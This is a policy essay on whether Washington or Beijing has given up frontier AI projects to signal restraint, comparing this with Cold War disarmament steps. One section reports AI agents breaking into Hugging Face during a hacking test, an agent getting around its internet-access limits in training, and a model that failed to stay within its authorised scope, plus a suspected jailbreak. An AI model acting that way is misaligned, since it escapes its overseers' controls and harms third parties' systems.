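Big sites are also easier to find and inspect than chips scattered among thousands of offices. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted rivals to build data centres in remote areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. A government that followed this advice would leave some of its most valuable AI equipment where its rival could see and threaten it. A government planning to break an agreement might prefer smaller, hidden facilities.

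Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when rivals cannot tell how advanced each other's AI is, which suggests that visible sites might make both sides safer. Brundage is more worried about speed, because competition encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If he is right, a buildout that is easy to observe could still be dangerous because of how quickly its owners put it to use.

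Inspection also has limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, argue that AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed. Inspectors can watch distinctive nuclear facilities, but to check an AI data centre they might have to look into a rival's military and commercial secrets. An agreement on the size of training runs might need less intrusive checks than one on military uses, since inspectors would not have to know what each model was for. But it would not cover progress from better algorithms, and it would become harder to enforce if China succeeded in training large models across many distant sites.

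Lock-in also affects bargaining. Once a data centre has customers and debts, its owners will fight to keep it running, so governments would find it easier to give up unbuilt capacity in negotiations. At the end of 2026, about seven-eighths of Stargate's planned capacity was not yet running. That leaves a lot to negotiate over, although some of it is already under construction or contract.

Unbuilt capacity is also the easiest to exaggerate. Yoder notes that states in a negotiation may pretend to want more than they do, so that they can trade away the excess for something they value. If states began to bargain over compute, governments would have a reason to announce huge programmes they never expected to finish. A rival would then have to discount the announcements and pay more attention to construction, chip deliveries and signed power contracts.

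## Has either government given up a frontier AI project?

Public sources up to early December 2026 contain no clear case of the American or Chinese government giving up a frontier AI project. Several events in 2026 resemble one: two American companies paused some of their training, the American government cut off access to two of the most capable models, and Chinese companies ordered few of the American chips they could have bought.

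A project counts as forgone only if a government decided against it, it was feasible, the reason was restraint, and the capability was not built. The table applies these four conditions to the main candidates.

| Candidate | Did a government decide? | Was it feasible? | Was the reason restraint? | Did the capability go unbuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training | No | Yes | Close to it: safety | No sign of more than a delay |
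| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Yes | Close to it: safety | No: the model exists |
| US suspends foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | Yes | Yes | No: security | No: the models existed and soon returned |
| US agencies stop using Anthropic's models | Yes | Yes | No: the company wanted limits on use | No: other suppliers took over |
| US limits chip exports | Yes | No American project at stake | No: they hold back China | Not in the United States |
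| Texas pauses grid approvals for data centres | Not the federal government | Yes | No sign of it | Developers can build elsewhere |
| China discourages purchases of Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes, within US limits | No: security and self-sufficiency | Some compute, at least for now |
| China curbs surplus data centres | Yes | Often doubtful | No: waste | Some compute, but no known frontier project |

### What the companies stopped

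OpenAI stopped the most work. During a test of its AI agents' hacking skills in July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 18 August the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards for success, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

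A broader pause followed in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and suspended other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

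In a smaller pause in August, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

There is no sign that any government asked for these pauses. They are still the closest either country came to restraint in building in 2026, because the companies gave up time, and probably revenue, over safety concerns. But GPT-6.1 Astra was already built, and competitors could keep training while OpenAI waited. Like OpenAI's decision to drop the Abilene site, one company's pause is weak evidence about the country's total buildout.

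The pauses would be weak evidence of US restraint even if the government had ordered them. A model that ignores its instructions and breaks into other people's computers is of little use in a race, so a racing state would also want its developers to stop and fix it. A government would show restraint more clearly by turning down a model that worked well.

### When Washington blocked two models

The US government came closest to stopping a frontier project in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation was voluntary, but the government turned to compulsion ten days later.

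On 12 June, US officials ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The officials' letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

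*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, dates the controls from 12 June to 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI faced a milder restriction around the same time, a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

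The government's order restricted who could use two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, and nothing in its account suggests that officials told it to stop developing new ones. A long suspension might have slowed the company's research by shutting out its foreign staff, but this one lasted 18 days.

A Chinese analyst could still learn from this episode that Washington can take a leading model off the market within hours, even at the expense of an American company with customers around the world. Anthropic warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". So the American government would have at least one way to enforce a limit on releases if it ever agreed to one. A limit on training would be harder to enforce, because a company can train a model without releasing it.

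An earlier dispute with Anthropic points in the opposite direction. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had asked that the military not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government gave up a frontier supplier because the supplier wanted limits. By May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. One court has since blocked part of the government's action, while another has allowed the Defense Department to keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

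The administration's later measures also do not restrict frontier development. In September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company should hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. These commitments deal with monitoring models, and a company could meet all of them while training the largest model it could afford. No single federal law governs AI development either, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity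 Oversight* (2026).

### Holding back the rival, or one location

American export controls are the oldest and probably the most consequential government limit on AI compute, but they restrict China's frontier AI. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a second-tier chip. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted access through overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

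American companies lose sales because of the export controls. But a racing state would gladly accept that loss to slow its rival, and a restrained state might accept it too if it distrusted China. Beijing can therefore learn very little from the controls about whether Washington would limit itself.

They also make it harder for China to demonstrate restraint. If a Chinese laboratory fails to train a larger model, American analysts can attribute that to a shortage of chips. To get credit for holding back, Beijing would have to give up a project it clearly had the chips to build.

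Limits on land and electricity restrict building in particular places. Texas has paused approvals of grid connections for data centres, and Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, but neither is a federal decision. A developer can look for another town or generate its own power, as SB Energy plans to do in southern Ohio. Enough local bans could slow the national buildout, and in the November midterm elections voters in both parties showed their opposition to unchecked growth. Trump responded by saying "Don't shut them off" and telling communities to take the companies' money.

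In the same briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, some foreign projects might never go ahead, which could temporarily reduce the companies' total compute. But his stated purpose is to have the data centres in the United States.

### The chips that China did not buy

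China has given up compute it could have bought. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator had earlier questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in another chip, the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In November 2026 Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

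This candidate meets more of the conditions than any American one. The state discouraged purchases of Western chips that were available, which probably left Chinese developers with less compute. Epoch AI expected those developers to keep preferring Western chips when they could get them, so the sacrifice was probably real.

China's decision to accept less compute now doesn't count as restraint, because it hopes to have more later from a supply it controls. Beijing cites security, and its drive for self-sufficiency is an obvious second motive. A patient state would do the same if it were racing. Trump sees the same logic from the US side. He told reporters he would accept selling China no chips at all, but warned that the Chinese would then "make them themselves".

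Bessent also has a stake in reporting low orders, since he favours a hard line on chips and low orders suggest that this policy costs little. Some buyers may have stayed away because of the licences or the price, or because they could rent better chips abroad. The November rule was meant to stop them from renting abroad, so H200 orders in 2027 may show how much of the shortfall was due to Chinese policy. If China still bought few H200s, it would be giving up more compute than before, though still to help its own chip industry.

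Beijing's curbs on surplus data centres are a weaker example of giving up a frontier AI project, because officials wanted to prevent waste rather than to limit AI, and data centres that would have stood idle were worth little.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Agreements between the two governments have so far covered the use of AI and talks about it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. A state racing to develop AI would give up little by agreeing to this, because an AI system that could launch missiles by itself would endanger its owner too.

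The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 also require neither government to give up much. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

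Bessent expected somewhat more from the November meeting in Shenzhen, where he thought the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments then measured capabilities the same way, they might later find it easier to agree on a threshold.

The meeting produced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship. The Shenzhen understanding that humans should take part in military decisions extends beyond the nuclear weapons covered by the 2024 statement, but it too restricts only how AI is used. The chip dispute remained unresolved, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures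 against the new American rule.

The day after the summit, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details or date, and in the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for new data centres. The guardrails could be anything from a list of forbidden military uses to a limit on training. A limit on training would be the first agreement between the two countries to restrain what they build. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

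### What each government says about slowing down

Before that announcement, Trump had consistently opposed slowing AI. Ahead of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In early October, The Star reported his position under the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The promise of joint guardrails is therefore a real change, but so far only in what he says.

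Not all American politicians agree with him. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. Her view is not government policy, but it gives Beijing some reason to think a future administration might be more willing to hold back.

Chinese leaders talk about risk more readily. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said that AI brought great opportunities as well as challenges to governance, and he asked how people would get along with "thinking machines" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). That summer he also called for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to The Standard. In September he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according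 to China's account (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In Shenzhen he said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*).

None of these statements includes a request to develop AI more slowly. China's language is more cautious than Trump's, but a government that is behind in computing power has an extra reason to favour international rules, which might restrain the leading country most. Xi may also mean what he says, and because his words fit both explanations, they are weak evidence for either.

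### Restraint that nobody would see

If either government cancelled a classified project, officials would probably not announce it, so the public record could miss it. An announcement would reveal that the project had existed and how far it had got. Officials might also fear looking weak at home or encouraging the rival to speed up.

A project that never started leaves even less evidence behind. An adviser may talk a minister out of a proposal, or an agency may decide not to ask for the money. For example, neither government is known to run a frontier model of its own. Outsiders cannot tell whether the US government never wanted one, since companies were already building such models, or whether someone proposed one and was turned down over safety concerns.

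China's record is harder to assess than America's. Lawsuits, leaks and company statements revealed the US government's dispute with Anthropic in detail, while Chinese officials face much less scrutiny. If caution about AI ended any of China's 100 or more scrapped data-centre projects, outsiders could not easily find out.

The invented numbers from the earlier example show roughly how much the absence of a known case should count against restraint. In that example, the analyst starts with a 20% chance that her rival is restrained, and a restrained state gives up a project with probability 0.20, compared with 0.02 for a racing state. Suppose outsiders discover half of all forgone projects. The probability that she finds nothing is then 0.90 if the rival is restrained (1 − 0.20 × 0.5) and 0.99 if it is racing (1 − 0.02 × 0.5).

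Finding no forgone project therefore lowers her estimate only from 0.20 to about 0.19. If outsiders would discover one forgone project in ten, her estimate stays at almost exactly 0.20. Even if they would discover every one, it falls only to 0.17, the same as when she sees a rival build.

Governments may have had many chances to hold back. If there were ten independent chances, and half of all forgone projects were discovered, the estimate would fall to about 0.09, which would seriously weaken the case for restraint. The real fall is probably much smaller because these chances, like the buildouts, share a cause. Each country has the same reason not to hold back as long as the other keeps building.

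The silence is much stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether either government has given up a frontier project to reassure its rival. Doing so would gain nothing unless the rival knew. A government could tell its rival privately, perhaps through the new dialogue, but the message would be hard to keep from the press for long if it changed how the other side behaved. It is therefore quite possible that one of the two governments has quietly held back somewhere, but less likely that either has done so to win the other's trust.

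## When states gave up weapons or programmes in the past, did rivals believe them?

Between 1969 and 1991, American and Soviet leaders several times publicly gave up weapons, troops or tests that they could have kept. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have done this with AI. Some of the Cold War steps met with scorn, while one brought matching cuts within nine days.

### Nixon ends the biological weapons programme

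On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon soon added toxins to the ban. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile and began converting its facilities, but continued defensive research.

The government said the weapons were unpredictable and had little military use. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries get one. The renunciation therefore served American interests even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return.

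Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The two superpowers then settled the final text, leaving out the British draft's ban on research and its inspection provisions. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

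At the end of 1971, shortly before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which were kept on standby to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. It continued in secret until at least 1992, and several Soviet and Russian leaders lied about it.

### Did Soviet officials think Nixon was lying?

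Soviet officials could see much of what the United States had done. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four officials around former weapons laboratories that were due to become cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. Slides from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe the Soviet visitors as "dismissive, disdainful". But the Soviet leadership had already decided to expand its own programme, so a better tour would probably have made no difference.

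The best account of Soviet thinking is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists. Those from the secret laboratories had all attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials knew the American programme had ended but may not have told the people making decisions.

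The usual Soviet story was that Washington had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Neither destroying the stockpile nor opening the old laboratories to visitors could disprove this. The United States would have had to show that no such work was going on anywhere in the country.

American intelligence gave the Soviet Union further reason to doubt Nixon's announcement. The FBI and the US Army had been using double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American weapons research, and after the announcement they sent messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Leitenberg calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from his interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision. The Soviet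 documents he consulted do not mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry wanted to hold back because they thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary now that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their view. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, opposed them and probably argued that the Americans were lying.

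Smirnov's side also had arguments that did not depend on what Nixon had done. Soviet biology lagged behind Western biology, and leading scientists found that the best way to get money for genetic engineering was to promise new weapons. The general staff worried about China as well as the United States. Secrecy added to the weapons' appeal, because an enemy could not prepare vaccines against germs it did not know about. A rival's restraint can make a hidden programme more valuable to a state willing to cheat.

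Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons clearly failed to stop the Soviet programme, but it is still uncertain whether Soviet leaders disbelieved him or believed him and cheated anyway. The documents on the Soviet decision to continue are still secret, and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed were not senior enough to know how the leadership had reached it.

### Carter cancels a bomber

On 30 June 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1, a bomber designed to get through Soviet air defences. The air force had wanted 244 of them, for more than $24 billion. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* reported that no president had ever cancelled such a large weapon system so close to production.

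But as a substitute for the B-1, Carter ordered the air force to put cruise missiles, which cost less than $1 million each, on its existing B-52 bombers. Time reported that Pentagon planners thought this would penetrate Soviet defences just as well and cost at least 20% less. Carter also brought the air force's cruise missile forward by three years. The B-1 test aircraft kept flying, partly so that he could change his mind.

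Carter said the B-1 bomber was too expensive and no longer necessary. He had already called it wasteful during his election campaign, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the B1 Bomber*. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had privately warned him that new Soviet defences might shorten the useful life of any new bomber force, possibly including the B-1 (Brzezinski (1977), *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Carter also expected Moscow to respond well if the United States limited its own nuclear programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers*, but he did not make the cancellation depend on any Soviet concession.

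The Soviet Union reacted with hostility when President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and chose cruise missiles instead. Tass, the official Soviet news agency, attacked his "militaristic plans" and said they had made arms control harder. Soviet officials feared the cruise missile more than any other American weapon, so to them Carter had replaced a bomber with something worse. At home, Senator Bob Dole called the decision "a clear signal to the Soviet Union" that the United States would negotiate from weakness (Office of Senator Bob Dole, *Dole Says Carter B-1 Decision Jeopardizes U.S. Security and SALT Position*, 1977). President Ronald Reagan revived the bomber in 1981, and the air force eventually bought 100.

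### Carter delays the neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen weapon that caused less blast and more radiation than an ordinary one. Commanders in NATO, the Western military alliance, wanted it so they could stop Soviet tanks without destroying much of West Germany, as The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait* explained in October 1978.

In April 1978 Carter postponed production of neutron weapons, and this time he asked for something in return. Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, said his final decision would depend partly on how much restraint the Soviet Union showed in its arms programmes and deployments, but he did not say how much would be enough. He also went ahead with modernising a missile warhead and an artillery weapon that the army could later fit with neutron components.

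Declassified documents suggest that Carter's delay of the neutron bomb had little to do with trust. According to Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, Carter thought the weapon's political disadvantages outweighed its military advantages. The plan had caused an uproar in Europe, and the Dutch parliament had voted against having the bomb in the Netherlands. In August Carter told Brzezinski that he would still produce and deploy it if the Europeans promised to accept it.

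In January, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had proposed in a letter to Carter that both countries renounce the neutron weapon (U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1978)). When Carter announced a delay instead, the Soviet news agency Tass said it "did not represent a significant renunciation" (The Press' *Moscow* (1978)). American officials said the next move was up to the Soviet Union, but many in Washington doubted that Moscow would make the concessions they wanted (The Press' *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978)).

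Soviet leaders took the delay more seriously in private than Tass did in public. *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978 (excerpt)* (CPSU Politburo, 1978) records Brezhnev saying that he had told the US secretary of state in advance about Soviet "steps in response". He also complained about Carter's "constant swings" between wanting better relations and calling for more arms.

The Soviet Union's main step was to promise not to produce neutron weapons unless the United States did. *Slow fuze on the neutron bomb*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, also mentions this offer. The Soviet Union gave up little by making it, because the bomb was mainly a weapon against massed tanks, and NATO had far fewer tanks. Washington had hoped for limits on the SS-20, a new mobile nuclear missile, but the Soviet Union kept deploying it.

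In October 1978 the United States announced it would start making components for the neutron bomb. The Soviet newspaper Izvestia accused Carter of introducing the weapon piece by piece to avoid alarming the public (The Press' *Crucial time for S.A.L.T. in Moscow* (1978)). In 1981 Reagan decided to produce complete weapons but keep them in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*.

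### Gorbachev stops testing, then withdraws tanks

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried restraint twice, with different results. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site to show that testing had stopped.

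The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. It said that the Soviet Union had just finished a burst of testing, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it could not properly verify a ban. Many officials thought the halt was propaganda. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop most American tests for a year, but dropped the idea before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

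The halt did hinder the Soviet military somewhat, since its weapon designers could not test for a year and a half while the Americans could. But a Soviet Union seeking an advantage might also have paused, especially after completing a series of tests, because it lost no weapons and could resume testing at any time.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. He would also remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. He would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and would also withdraw units trained and equipped to cross rivers under fire.

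NATO feared these forces most because a surprise attack on Western Europe would depend on them, and a Soviet leader planning one would have been very reluctant to give them up. Satellites and Western observers could watch the tanks leave, and re-forming the divisions and moving them back would take months or years. Gorbachev did not make the cuts conditional on a Western response. One of his reasons for making them was to save money, since the armed forces strained a weak economy.

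Even so, the US government did not believe Gorbachev immediately. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western allies. After the cuts, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would still have many more tanks than NATO. In May Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside the Soviet Union. Most remaining doubters believed Gorbachev only when he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year.

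The troop cuts also came after other concessions. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let American inspectors into Soviet bases, and by December 1988 Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. It is hard to separate the effect of the speech from the effect of these concessions. If Gorbachev had announced the same cuts in 1985, Washington might have been much slower to respond.

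### Bush and Gorbachev match each other

Hardliners briefly overthrew Gorbachev in August 1991, and the failed coup left American officials worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up.

On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range, ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev agreed to similar steps on 5 October and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended the promises.

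Bush gave up many weapons without losing much military strength. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Germany had reunited, so many of the shells would have exploded in countries the United States now wanted to protect. Both sides also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

There was no treaty or inspection system. The two countries could see some withdrawals, but neither could count the other's warheads in storage. American officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises. The United States left several hundred nuclear bombs in Europe, and Russia probably still has between one and two thousand short-range nuclear weapons.

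The exchange worked despite weak verification because it did not require much trust. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons moved to safer storage, even if the Soviets never destroyed them. The Soviet Union would have gained little by cheating while both countries could still destroy each other with their remaining missiles. The exchange is therefore better evidence that rivals can cooperate when each side gains even if the other cheats than that a unilateral step can overcome deep distrust.

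### What made some steps more convincing?

| Step | Value of what the state gave up | Substitute | What the rival could see | How easy was it to reverse? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Disputed; low in the official American view | Nuclear weapons | The destruction, but not whether work continued elsewhere | Fairly easy: the knowledge remained | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
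| B-1 bomber, 1977 | High | Cruise missiles | The cancellation and the substitute | Fairly easy: test aircraft kept flying | Condemned the substitute |
| Neutron bomb, 1978 | Moderate | Modernised ordinary warheads | The announcement | Very easy: it was only a delay | Promised not to build its own first |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–1987 | Moderate | Existing, tested weapons | Whether large tests took place | Very easy | Kept testing |
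| Soviet troops and tanks, 1988 | High | Large remaining forces | Tanks and troops leaving | Slow | Reviewed its policy, then proposed cuts for both sides |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low by then | Long-range nuclear weapons | Some withdrawals, but few details of storage | Hard once the warheads were destroyed | Made similar cuts |

Military value alone does not explain how rivals responded. The B-1 was worth much more to the United States in 1977 than nuclear artillery was in 1991, yet the Soviet Union matched only the artillery cut. The Soviet tank withdrawal announced in 1988 mattered more to the United States because it removed a specific threat, whereas cancelling the B-1 removed one threat but hastened another.

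Visible disarmament reassured outsiders only when they could see the thing they were worried about. Western governments feared an attack by Soviet tanks and could watch the tanks leave. But Soviet officials who suspected hidden laboratories learned almost nothing from watching Americans destroy an old stockpile.

A specific request also seems to have helped. Carter asked for unspecified "restraint", which let the Soviet Union choose a response that required little of it. Bush named types of weapon, so Gorbachev could reply with a similar list. But Gorbachev's request in 1985 was just as specific, and it failed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing.

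Leaders who give something up have to explain the decision to both their own public and their rivals. Nixon and Carter told Americans that the weapons they gave up were unnecessary, because voters dislike losing anything useful. A Soviet analyst who believed them would have concluded that they had sacrificed very little. But if they had told Moscow how valuable the weapons were, critics at home would have used the statement against them.

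Six steps in one rivalry cannot show which of these features matters most. The more successful steps all came late, when the Soviet Union was weaker and its leader wanted better relations, so warmer relations may explain both the cuts and the trust in them.

### Why AI is a harder case

A government that gives up an AI project may find that a company trains a similar system within months, and a rival will know this. When OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the adjacent site. A cancelled weapon has no other customer, so when Carter stopped buying the B-1, no company kept building the bombers for other buyers.

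Tanks are mainly military, so withdrawing them is a fairly clear sign of restraint. Compute has many civilian uses, which makes AI more like biology, where the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union hid much of its later biological weapons work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union wrongly suspected that the American work had moved to companies. A similar suspicion about AI would be more reasonable, because companies already develop the leading American models. If the United States cancelled a frontier model at a national laboratory, a Chinese analyst who suspected that a company was continuing the work could easily be right. American analysts would have similar doubts about Chinese companies that rent computing from state-owned operators.

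AI may in one way be easier to observe than a germ weapons programme. A secret germ laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, but a data centre of several gigawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. If the largest models continue to need such sites, not building one would be almost as visible as withdrawing a tank division. But Gorbachev could disband the tank divisions by order because the state owned them, and a US president could not cancel most large American data centres in the same way because they are private.

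## What would a forgone project have to look like to count as a signal?

A forgone AI project signals restraint only if a racing state would find it harder to give up than a restrained state would. Giving up something valuable may otherwise convince nobody, as Carter found when he cancelled the B-1 bomber.

A restrained state and a racing state would lose the same data centre by forgoing it, but they hope for different things in return. The restrained state most wants both sides to hold back, and its sacrifice might bring that about. The racing state would rather keep building while its rival stops, so it has a strong reason to fake restraint, for example by cancelling a project that was about to fail or by quietly moving the work. Most of the requirements for a convincing signal are there to rule out such fakes.

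### Was there a project to give up?

The project must have been feasible and funded. Otherwise a government could announce a data centre, cancel it and claim credit for restraint. A site with permits, a power supply, chip orders and committed lenders is much harder to fake. The best time to cancel is therefore fairly late, when a rival can see that the project would have gone ahead, but before the owner has spent most of the money.

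A forgone project counts as a signal only if the government decided to forgo it. When a company drops a site on its own, a rival country learns about the company's finances and forecasts. A published order or a new law would show that the government was responsible, especially if it also stopped other companies from taking over the project.

A cancelled project counts as a signal only if it was not cancelled for lack of money, power or chips, or because of a technical failure. These problems stop data centres in states that are racing as well as in those showing restraint, so a rival that suspects one of them will learn little from the cancellation. American export controls make this requirement especially hard for China to meet.

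### Would the loss be real and lasting?

Forgoing a project counts as a signal only if the state loses some ability to build or run frontier systems. If it gives up a data centre full of old chips, or one that rents computing to small shops, it loses money but hardly any frontier capability.

The compute must also not reappear elsewhere. To check this, a rival has to compare the country's total compute with what it would have been if the project had gone ahead. Watching one site isn't enough, because the chips meant for it may go to another state or company. A government could make this comparison easier by cancelling the chip orders along with the building, or by publishing a limit on the national total.

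For a forgone project to count as a signal, restarting it should be slow or expensive. A state that can restart within a week can pause, wait for its rival to dismantle something, and then carry on. But even a state that intends restraint may be afraid to take a step it can never reverse. A reasonable compromise is for restarting to take longer than the rival needs to notice and respond. If the rival would notice within a month and could restart its own project within six months, a two-year delay protects it well.

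### Could a rival check it and understand it?

Outsiders must be able to check that a government really gave something up by forgoing a project, because a state that is still racing could lie about it. They also need to know the government's reason, since without one a rival may attribute the cancellation to local protests or a change of technology.

A government that wants something in return should name it and set a deadline. Where Carter asked for "restraint", Washington could ask China not to build a particular cluster of chips, and promise to resume American construction after a year if China has not complied. A reason and a request are both easy to give, so they add little credibility on their own, but they help the rival understand the sacrifice and how to answer it.

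### A hypothetical case in Milam County

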